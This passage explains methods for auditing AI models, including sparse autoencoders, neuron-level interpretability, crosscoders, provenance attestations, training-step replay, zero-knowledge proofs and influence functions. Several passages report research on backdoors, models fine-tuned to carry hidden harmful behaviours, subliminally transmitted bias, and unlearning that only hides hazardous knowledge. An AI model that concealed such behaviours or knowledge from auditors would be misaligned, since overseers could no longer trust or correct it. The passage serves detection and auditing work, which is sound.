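Patching tests a candidate that someone has already proposed. Anthropic (2023) argued against using the single neuron, the obvious unit to try, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one image model, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so several concepts share each neuron. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to undo this sharing.

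They start by running the model on a large body of text and recording the activations at one place inside it, say 4,000 numbers for each word. An encoder turns this list, $h$, into a longer list, $z$, of perhaps 32,000 numbers, and a decoder, $D$, tries to rebuild the original list from the longer one. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in $z$, which penalises every nonzero entry, and a larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty. With a suitable $\lambda$, only a few dozen of the 32,000 entries are active on any one word. Each entry is called a feature. A researcher or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and guesses what concept it represents. The guess then needs a causal test. If it is right, setting the feature to zero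 should remove the concept from the model's output, and increasing the feature should introduce it.

A sparse autoencoder is itself designed by optimisation, and it is trained to rebuild its input accurately from few features, not to find the features that the model uses. Barez and colleagues list several consequences. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10–50% of the features are never or almost never active. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead, so an auditor who relied on the general feature as an alarm would miss cases. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values often share fewer than half of their features. A claim that a model "has a feature for deception" therefore depends partly on the autoencoder used.

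An explanation of a model's internals can also be spurious. In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis identified brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. An auditor can guard against this by asking for the same analysis of an untrained copy of the network. If the explanation is just as plausible for the untrained copy, it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

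### Are single neurons readable after all?

By late 2026 several groups were arguing that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's calculations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They used gradients to estimate which neurons mattered to a given output, then intervened on those neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In another task, the model had to work out which state a city was in and then name that state's capital, for example going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state. Steering them changed the model's final answer in the way the explanation predicts, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

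In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says these figures are rough and depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. An earlier project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in 2023, by its most generous measure.

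Cammarata's colleagues ran more direct tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a more informative test, they removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

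*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in an open Llama model contributes "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron would look like a mixture if judged only by what activates it.

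If these results hold up, one auditor could name a neuron and another could repeat the test, without first having to train an autoencoder and defend it as well. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 is the same neuron for everyone who has the model, whereas features change from one autoencoder to the next.

A model can still be hard to read as a whole even if its individual neurons are readable. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that a reader could ignore most of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise when measuring 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per word as the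 smallest. An auditor therefore has more neurons to examine in a larger model, even if each one is readable.

### One mechanism, several possible origins

Even a complete and correct explanation of the mechanism behind a behaviour may not show how the behaviour originated. Language models trained to reason at length often write "wait" before they reconsider a step. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) studies this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The method is to identify the internal features that most affect the probability of "wait", strengthen or weaken them, and observe how the reasoning changes.

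Even if this work explained every step that leads to "wait", it would not show why the model acquired the habit. DeepSeek made this model by training a Llama model on text written by R1, a larger DeepSeek model, so the smaller model could have learned the habit by imitation. R1 itself had gone through reinforcement learning, where the same habit could have become more common because attempts that included it scored better. Two models could therefore have much the same circuit even if one learned it from copied text and the other from a reward. A developer trying to correct the habit would need to know its origin, because the first model would need different training text and the second a different way of scoring attempts.

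An investigator can even infer the wrong cause from a model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which a student model acquired a hidden bias from a teacher model through seemingly unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. An investigator who found a feature for that bias would naturally search the training data for passages that expressed it, but would find none.

Knowing a mechanism still narrows down what could have happened in training. If part of the classifier responds only to the exact lettering of one hospital's name, the training scans almost certainly included that name. Narrowing the possibilities further requires evidence from training itself.

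### Dating a mechanism with checkpoints

The induction head is the best-known mechanism whose formation during training has been dated. It is a type of attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones. In a sequence such as A B C A B, an induction head helps the model predict that C comes next. An earlier head first marks each position with the item before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the second B, the induction head finds the position with that mark and makes C more probable.

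Barez and colleagues describe how Olsson and colleagues worked out in 2022 when this circuit formed in training. For each checkpoint, they subtracted the model's error on the 50th token (a word or part of a word) from its error on the 500th to measure how much the model gains from a longer text. Early on, the models relied on word frequencies and gained nothing from the earlier occurrence of A B. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and the gain from longer texts rose sharply. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump, so someone who watched the loss alone could easily have missed the change.

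The heads and the improvement could appear in the same window without one causing the other. Removing the heads from a finished model shows that it depends on them now, but not that their formation produced the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to build in the circuit's first step, which marks each position with the previous item. Models with one layer, which otherwise never learn to use context in this way, then learned to do so, and in deeper models the change came earlier. Because this experiment intervened on the circuit's formation, it is much better evidence of what produced the improvement than the timing is.

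The date also does little to identify which training data were responsible. Chan and colleagues, also in 2022, trained models on artificial sequences and found that the ability to learn from context emerged only if items came in bursts and many kinds of item were rare. The cause was the statistics of the whole training set. An auditor who searched only the text used in training between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens might find nothing unusual.

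Other features are harder to date, because a model's internal representations drift during training and an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint does worse on the next. To handle this drift, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains a single set of features on several checkpoints together, with a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. Each feature's strength can then be measured at every checkpoint. If its strength is close to zero at one checkpoint and large at the next, the feature probably appeared in between. Outsiders can do such work on open model families like Pythia, whose checkpoints and training text are public.

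The point at which a behaviour forms in one training run is a better guide to other runs for some behaviours than for others. In 2024, Chang and colleagues followed one million words and word pieces through five training runs, all from text the models had not trained on. The models learned frequent words and word pieces earlier, and their results for these varied less within and between runs. This is somewhat discouraging for auditors, who often care most about rare behaviours.

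According to Barez and colleagues, the parts of a model that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same, and in some artificial tasks an ability appeared and later faded while the loss was still falling. An explanation tested on one checkpoint may therefore fail on the next, so an audit report should name the checkpoint it describes.

Checkpoints also reduce the computation needed for counterfactual retraining. Researchers can restart training from a saved checkpoint several times, change one thing in each continuation and compare the results. If the classifier began to depend on the hospital label between two checkpoints, the company could resume training from the earlier one with scans chosen so that the label was uninformative. This would test whether the later scans were needed for the dependence, but it would not rule out that earlier scans had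 made the model more likely to develop it.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else trained, so an auditor often has only two versions to compare, the base model and the fine-tuned model. A crosscoder, the tool used in *Crosscoding Through Time*, can learn one set of features for both. Fine-tuning may have added the features that are strong in the fine-tuned model but absent from the base model.

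Some of these features are not new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two causes of this error. The penalty that keeps the list of active features short can push a feature's strength in the base model to zero even though the base model uses it. The base model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of features, in which case the crosscoder counts the concept as new. Either error could lead an auditor to blame the company that fine-tuned the model for something already present in the base model.

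*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests an improved crosscoder on ten models in which researchers had used narrow fine-tuning to create a known behaviour. The models included some that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, one trained for a secret-word game, and one that had acquired a trait through seemingly unrelated data. The new method reserves some features for whatever the two versions of a model do not share. A method counted as successful if it found a feature whose most strongly activating texts fitted the behaviour and which changed the behaviour when researchers steered it. The new method succeeded on all ten models, an older method on six, and two standard crosscoders on five and four.

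These numbers are encouraging, but everyone knew that each model had a behaviour to find, and auditors seldom know this in practice. Blind tests, in which the investigators do not know what was planted, are harder.

Neurons allow a simpler comparison, because fine-tuning changes their parameters but leaves each neuron in its place. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. A behaviour that relies on a reused function therefore originates partly in the first developer's training, which produced the function, and partly in the second developer's, which put it to a new use. They also examined models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of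 the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who saw only that the model failed to answer questions might have accepted a claim that the knowledge was gone.

### Limits in late 2026

Most methods for finding circuits explain a single word of output. It remains hard to explain behaviour over a long answer, let alone over hours of work by an agent. One approach replaces parts of a model with more readable approximations, but Barez and colleagues report that training these for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. The approximations are also imperfect. In a fairly small model with 18 layers, the version with all of these parts replaced gave the same most likely next word as the original on only about half of the prompts.

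A careful explanation of a model's internals can still be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a type of algebra. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. Wu and colleagues then showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that covered them. These networks were small and trained on one precisely defined task, whereas the systems that hospitals and banks buy are far more complex.

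Understanding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it, since other routes in the network may produce the same behaviour after an engineer removes the first. In nearly all studies of when a mechanism formed, researchers first worked out the finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. Few have predicted a change before it happened, so an auditor can use checkpoints to reconstruct a history but should be wary of a developer who offers them as an early-warning system.

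Barez and colleagues recommend that reports state how much of the model an analysis covered. Current methods cannot support the claim "No deception circuit exists", because it covers the whole network. An auditor could instead report that "we found no deception circuit among the top 10% of parts and connections, ranked by estimated importance", which another auditor can check. In the patching test on the pneumonia classifier, the suspected neurons accounted for 80% of the label's influence on one scan. The report should likewise give that figure, state how many other scans the auditor tested, and record that the remaining 20% reached the output by a route nobody had found.

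## Provenance: recording and proving what went into a system

The company that made the pneumonia classifier might claim that it used only scans that patients had agreed to share. An auditor cannot check this from the finished network, so they need the classifier's *provenance*, the record of the data, code, settings and steps used to make it. Developers usually keep some such record for their own use, but the auditor also needs independent evidence that it is accurate, because the company being audited wrote it.

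### What a complete record holds

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a developer can record about a training run:

- the datasets, with the exact version of each and the rules for sampling from them
- the training scripts and their configuration
- the software libraries, with version numbers
- the settings, such as step size, batch size and random seeds (the starting values from which a computer generates its random numbers)
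- the type of processor and its driver software
- the start and end times, and fingerprints of the logs and output files

Systems built in several stages need a fuller record. If the developer started from someone else's model, the record should identify that model, which needs a record of its own. The same applies to any model that wrote some of the training data, since it can pass on its biases. For reinforcement learning, the record should include the test or judge that assigned the rewards, every change to it during the run, the rollouts, and the saved checkpoints.

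The processor belongs on the list because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Graphics processors split large sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the results can vary. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that the same calculation sometimes gives slightly different numbers even when repeated on the same machine. Small differences can build up over thousands of training steps, so a rerun with the same data, code and seeds may still end with different parameters.

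### Tying a record to one file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files share one. The company could therefore identify everything in its record by hash. These are invented, and much shorter than real ones:

| Item | Hash |
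|---|---|
| 20,000 scans with diagnoses | 7c1e |
| Training code | 02ab |
| Settings and seeds | e94d |
| Finished classifier | b3f0 |

The company then signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. A hospital that downloads the classifier computes the hash of its own copy. If the result is b3f0 and the signature is valid, the company made these claims about this file. If someone has swapped the classifier, the hash won't match, and if someone has edited the record, the signature check will fail.

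The company can commit itself to a dataset without publishing it. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each scan, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until a single hash remains. To prove later that one scan was in the dataset without revealing the other 19,999, the company discloses that scan and about 15 other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the final one.

The hash and the signature make it hard for the company to change its account later, but they don't make the record true. If the company trained on stolen scans and listed the approved ones, both checks would still pass.

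### Signed attestations

An attestation is a signed, checkable statement that a particular system came from particular inputs or steps. Tan and colleagues propose a scheme that uses two existing tools for ordinary software: in-toto, a format for statements about how software was built, and Sigstore, a service for signing them. Each statement contains the hash of the model file. Before a model enters a company's systems, an automatic gate checks the signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and then admits, quarantines or blocks the model.

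In their example, a team downloads a model from a public website. Nobody has signed the file, and its format allows hidden code to run when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so that someone can repackage the model or supply the evidence.

Hashing and signing take little computation for a model of any size, but Tan and colleagues only outline how to measure the gate's delays and false alarms. They also warn that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger. A developer can sign an accurate record of a model that contains a backdoor.

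A chip, rather than the company, can sign the statement. Some processors run a program in a sealed-off area and sign a certificate identifying the program that ran there. This is fast, but Xia, Xu and Wang point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues add that such chips have a recurring problem with side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing.

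### Re-checking a sample of the training steps

An auditor could test a training record by repeating the whole run, but for a large model this would cost as much as the original. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, repeat a small random sample of it instead. Their software runs beside the training program and does three things:

1. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the parameters, the batch of data, and the running averages that the training method keeps.
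2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new parameters and averages. These have to match the opening fingerprints of the next record, so the records form a chain.
3. It picks about 1% of the updates at random, runs them again from the saved values, and compares the results.

If the company made $k$ false updates and the software replays each update with probability $p$, the chance of replaying at least one false update is

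$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, a single false update goes undetected 99% of the time. The chance of catching at least one is 63% with 100 false updates and over 99% with 500. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant a behaviour in a model. A short fine-tuning run is harder to audit because a handful of updates may be enough to change the model, so the auditor would have to replay a larger share of the run.

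A dishonest company might also edit the parameters between updates. Fingerprinting billions of parameters in full at every step would be slow, so the software multiplies each table of parameters by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the result. An edit to a few parameters almost certainly changes this hash. To keep the hash the same, the company would have to change many parameters together, which a replay is more likely to expose. Liu and Sharma attacked their own method by training a model with 100 million parameters to change its answers while keeping its fingerprint the same. All the altered models they report failed the check.

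The tests covered models with up to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, on two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory, so a ten-day run would take just under twelve days at most. This overhead is small for what the method offers. However, the fast version assumes that the company cannot forge or modify a deliberately scrambled program running on its own machines, which a determined company with good engineers might manage to do.

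The records can also show whether a given text was in the training data. For example, an auditor with access to the data could confirm that it did not include the questions from a public test. However, the fingerprints match only exact text, so this check would miss paraphrased or translated questions.

Replays work best if a repeated step gives exactly the same numbers. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that exact repeatability adds 1.6–8.2% to training time for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors. One common way of splitting larger models across processors is much harder to make repeatable, and existing fixes reduce communication speed by 64–89%.

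If a second party repeats the whole run, a referee can settle a disagreement with very little work. The referee compares the two parties' fingerprints at the halfway point, then searches the first half in the same way if they differ, or the second half if they agree. For a run of a million steps, the referee needs about 20 comparisons to find the step where the two runs diverge, and then repeats only that step. Allen and colleagues describe such schemes, which need at least one honest party and someone to pay for the second run.

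### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company show that it followed the declared procedure while keeping the scans and the parameters secret. The company publishes commitments, which are fingerprints that fix the data and parameters without revealing them. It then computes a proof that the declared training step turns one set of committed parameters into another. The auditor can check this proof quickly and learns only that the step was carried out as declared.

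An auditor can check a network's calculation without repeating it. Much of the arithmetic consists of long sums, which the auditor checks by sending the company random challenges, one after another. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 challenges, because each one halves the number of terms left. Each of the company's answers must be consistent with the one before, and the auditor would almost certainly catch a company that made up the total. For functions that do not reduce to sums, a table lists the permitted inputs and outputs, and the company proves that every pair it used is in the table.

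The computing burden falls on whoever produces the proof, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, were the first to prove fine-tuning steps for large language models. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that each proof takes 122–249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the training step itself. At 249 seconds per proof, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

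In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report a faster time of 16.8–31.2 seconds per step. Their proofs also cover a list of data sources, licences and quotas, so a company could show that no more than an agreed share of its training data came from one source. Xia and colleagues could not find the size of the model used, so these times are hard to compare with the others.

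Proving that a whole network was trained from scratch is much further off. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image network far smaller than today's language models. Its own method instead proves that a finished model gets a certain score on data the auditor chooses, so the computation needed does not depend on the length of training. For the main parts of the calculation, the proof takes 41–59 seconds at 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and checking it takes less than half a second. Although the paper's title includes the phrase "proof of training", such a proof does not establish the model's provenance, and a company could pass with a model it had stolen.

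Most of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the company ran. Processors train with rounded decimals, while the proofs need whole-number arithmetic, so the developer converts the model first. An auditor then needs separate evidence that the converted model behaves like the one in use.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around both problems for the largest models. The company would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and a device belonging to the auditor would hash the traffic between the company's machines, so that the company couldn't invent a training run. Afterwards the auditor would pick steps at random, and the company would have to prove that it had carried them out, including the rounding as it occurred. For a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million, they estimate an extra cost of $2–10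 million. An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving training at this scale at about 500,000 times. Nobody has built the system yet. Its designers expect a working version to take about three years, list thirteen unsolved problems, and leave out reinforcement learning for now.

### What outsiders can test without the records

Many developers disclose very little about their training data, and an outsider may have only the model to work with. Language models usually predict text from their training data a little better than similar text they have never seen. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, build a test on this difference. They split a document into passages, score how well the model predicts each one, and combine the scores so that a few revealing passages count heavily. Then they compare the total with the totals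 for $n$ documents known to be absent from the training data:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of absent documents scoring at least as high}}{1 + n}$$

If none of 99 absent documents scores as high, $p$ is 0.01. The table gives the share of training documents that the test identified when it wrongly flagged 1% or 5% of absent ones.

| Documents | Stage of training | Found at 1% false alarms | Found at 5% |
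|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Original training | 15.6% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic educational text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 82.1% |

A negative result for a single paper is therefore weak evidence that it was not in the training data, since the stricter test misses about 84% of the papers that were. A positive result can also mislead. If an auditor tests 10,000 papers, of which 100 were in the training data, the test would flag about 16 of those and 99 of the others, so most of the flagged papers would not have been in the training data. Niu and colleagues use a correction that usually kept wrongly flagged papers below 10% of all flagged papers when that was the target limit.

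Whole collections are easier to test than single documents. When half of the scientific papers in a collection came from the training data, the test flagged about 75% of collections of 30 papers as unusual, and all collections of 100. But it identified fewer than 10% of the papers that came from the training data. A publisher might therefore have good evidence that a developer used its journals without being able to say which articles.

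Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data are easier to detect because the model is trained on them repeatedly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medical records were the easiest to detect after only two passes. The test also requires the absent documents used for comparison to resemble the suspected ones. If they are newer or about different subjects, the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. When Niu and colleagues changed the mix of answer lengths in the medical comparison set, false accusations rose above the 10% limit in one setting.

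Reinforcement learning leaves weaker traces of this kind, because it mostly changes a model's style and habits rather than the text it remembers. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) therefore proposes planting evidence in advance. The auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and gives good ratings to answers that include an odd pattern, such as a particular string of emoji. If the company trains on the documents and ratings, against its own policy, the marker will make the new model slightly more likely to produce the pattern.

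Chen and colleagues trained 50 models that followed the policy and 50 that broke it. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they detected 67% of the violations in a question-answering task and 60% in a meeting-summary task. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data. In a dataset of the usual size, that is several hundred to over a thousand conversations, all of which have to survive the company's filtering. Because the examples must be planted before training, an auditor who arrives afterwards cannot use the method.

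Outsiders can also test whether one model descends from another. If a company fine-tunes a published model and presents the result as its own, comparing hashes won't help, because changing even one parameter changes the hash. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, start from the parameters of the suspected parent $P$ and child $C$. They subtract one set from the other and add the difference to the parent's starting values, $\theta_0$:

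$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

The result is a third network that should contain what fine-tuning removed or altered. All three networks then receive the same probe inputs. If the child $C$ came from the parent $P$, the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge in the third network should add up to the knowledge in the parent. If the models are unrelated, the subtraction should produce a jumble and the sum should not match. The method is meant to catch stolen models and false claims of parenthood, in which someone presents, for example, a model's grandparent as its parent. The theorem shows only that every true child must pass, so some unrelated models might pass too. The auditor also needs both sets of parameters and the parent's starting values, so a company that offers its model only through a website would have to cooperate or face a court order.

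### A valid certificate for a model that fails

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cryptographically valid certificate can still be misleading. In one experiment, a model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. The proof was valid and the model in use was the one the auditor had certified, but the company had known the audit data before it settled on a model and had prepared its training data with the audit in mind.

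Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly open to this problem. They propose that the company commit to its model, and that the auditor then test it on fresh data not used to make it. Liang and colleagues require the same order. The auditor can't keep reusing the same test data, because the company learns something about the data from each audit. In practice, getting enough fresh data may be harder than the cryptography, since good medical test data are scarce.

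### Inputs and causes

Suppose the pneumonia classifier comes with a proof of each training step, every check succeeds, and the auditor confirms that scan number 8,412 was one of the 20,000 scans used in training. Nothing in the record shows which scans mattered to the classifier's behaviour.

Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the data and $s$ for the seeds. A perfect record establishes that

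$$\theta = A(D, s)$$

Whether scan $z$ caused some behaviour depends on $A(D \setminus \{z\}, s)$, the model that the company would have got without that scan. Nobody trained that model, so the record can't describe it. Leaving out one scan would probably shift most of the parameters slightly and change hardly any diagnoses, whereas giving both hospitals the same share of sick patients might end the classifier's reliance on the label. The record lists both the scan and the unequal mix of patients, but doesn't show which matters more.

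A good record can still help someone looking for causes to rule some out. For example, the lack of dated training scans rules out the story about check-up patients. A record also makes counterfactual retraining possible, because repeating a run with one thing changed requires knowing what the run consisted of. For large models such reruns are usually too expensive, so researchers estimate the contribution of particular data instead. Without a rerun or such an estimate, even a perfect record may explain nothing about a behaviour.

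## Tracing a behaviour to training data

Attribution is an estimate of how much particular training data caused a behaviour. Data caused a behaviour if the behaviour would have been different without the data. Suppose 500 of the pneumonia classifier's 20,000 training scans came from a portable scanner, and nearly all of those 500 showed very sick patients. An auditor suspects that the classifier learned from these scans to output "pneumonia" whenever it detects the marks of a portable scanner. The direct test is to retrain the classifier without the 500 scans.

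Let $B$ be the measured behaviour, here the percentage of healthy people's portable scans that the classifier labels "pneumonia". As before, $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data and $s$ the seeds. The effect of a set of examples $S$ is

$$\tau_B(S) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,B(A(D, s)) - B(A(D \setminus S, s))\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds. One pair of runs is not enough, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. With invented figures, three seeds might give 52%, 60% and 68% when the portable scans are in the training data, and 14%, 20% and 26% when they are not. The effect is then 60 − 20 = 40 percentage points. The company should also retrain after removing 500 scans at random, since losing any 500 scans may change something. If random removal shifts the figure by only a point or two, the auditor has strong evidence that the portable scans were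 responsible.

This procedure is called counterfactual retraining, and researchers judge methods that need less computation against it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls it the ground-truth definition of influence but says it is intractable in most practical settings. An auditor who doesn't already suspect particular scans would have to remove each of the 20,000 in turn and retrain. With three seeds per scan, that makes 60,000 training runs, or nearly seven years at an hour each. Researchers therefore try to predict the result of retraining without actually retraining.

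### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics for this purpose. Rather than removing an example, it uses calculus to work out from the finished model what would happen if the example's weight in training changed very slightly.

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise $\bar{L}(\theta)$, the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example, $z$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters, $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, are then the ones that minimise

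$$\bar{L}(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

Here $L(z, \theta)$ is the loss on $z$. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the example's own term in the average, which is the same as removing it. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

$$\nabla \bar{L}(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This has to stay true as $\epsilon$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

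$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. Each entry gives how fast the slope of the average loss along one parameter changes as that parameter, or another, moves. Roughly, $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the pull of one example on the parameters, and $H$ is how stiffly the whole training set holds them in place. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, amounts to dividing the pull by the stiffness.

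Removing $z$ means multiplying this rate of change by $-1/n$. If the auditor cares about some number $M$ that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on a test case, the estimated change in it is

$$M(\hat\theta_{-z}) - M(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla M(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z$, and the symbol $\top$ means that the two lists on either side of it are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up.

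A model with one parameter, fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 4, 6 and 14, illustrates the formula. Its parameter $\theta$ minimises the average of $\frac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$ over the values $z$, so $\theta$ is their mean, 6. The slope of the loss for one value is $\theta - z$, and the Hessian is 1. For 14 the slope is 6 − 14 = −8, so the formula predicts that removing 14 will change the mean by −8/5 = −1.6. The mean of the other four numbers is 4, so the actual change is −2.

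| Value removed | Actual change in the mean | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | +0.8 |
| 4 (either one) | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | −2 | −1.6 |

The estimates rank the values correctly, but each is a fifth too small. The formula is meant for tiny changes, and removing one value out of five is a large one. In effect, the formula divides by 5, while the true calculation divides by 4. With 20,000 values, each estimate would be too small by only one part in 20,000.

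A straight-line estimate can also overshoot. Suppose the auditor measures the squared error on a new value of 4 as $\frac{1}{2}(4-\theta)^2$. The error is 2 with all five numbers and 0 without the 14. The formula predicts a fall of 3.2, which would make the error negative.

Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They used a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point, as the derivation requires. For one wrongly classified image, they picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed each one in turn and retrained. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. The estimates also showed that some training images of a 7 made the classifier less likely to recognise another 7, because the model treated them as very different. A search for similar images would have missed this.

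Barez and colleagues report that the original formula does poorly on large neural networks, which break its assumptions: training rarely stops at a minimum, and the Hessian often has no usable inverse. In some directions the stiffness is close to zero, and dividing by it gives enormous, unstable numbers. The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with a related table that always has an inverse. The score then estimates how the parameters would move if training gave the example more weight while keeping the model's predictions and parameters close to their present values. That may be worth knowing, but it is no longer the effect of retraining without the example.

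The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 quintillion entries. A common approximation called K-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a layer that turns 4,000 numbers into another 4,000, K-FAC stores 32 million entries instead of 256 trillion. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the resulting estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers deleted or reweighted the data of language models.

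### Two documents, either of which would do

Even perfect retraining can give a misleading answer if it removes one example at a time. Suppose that documents P and Q contain the same false claim about a drug, and that training on either one is enough to make a model repeat it. Removing only one document changes nothing, because the other remains, so each publisher could truthfully say that the model would have repeated the claim without its document. Removing both documents would end the behaviour.

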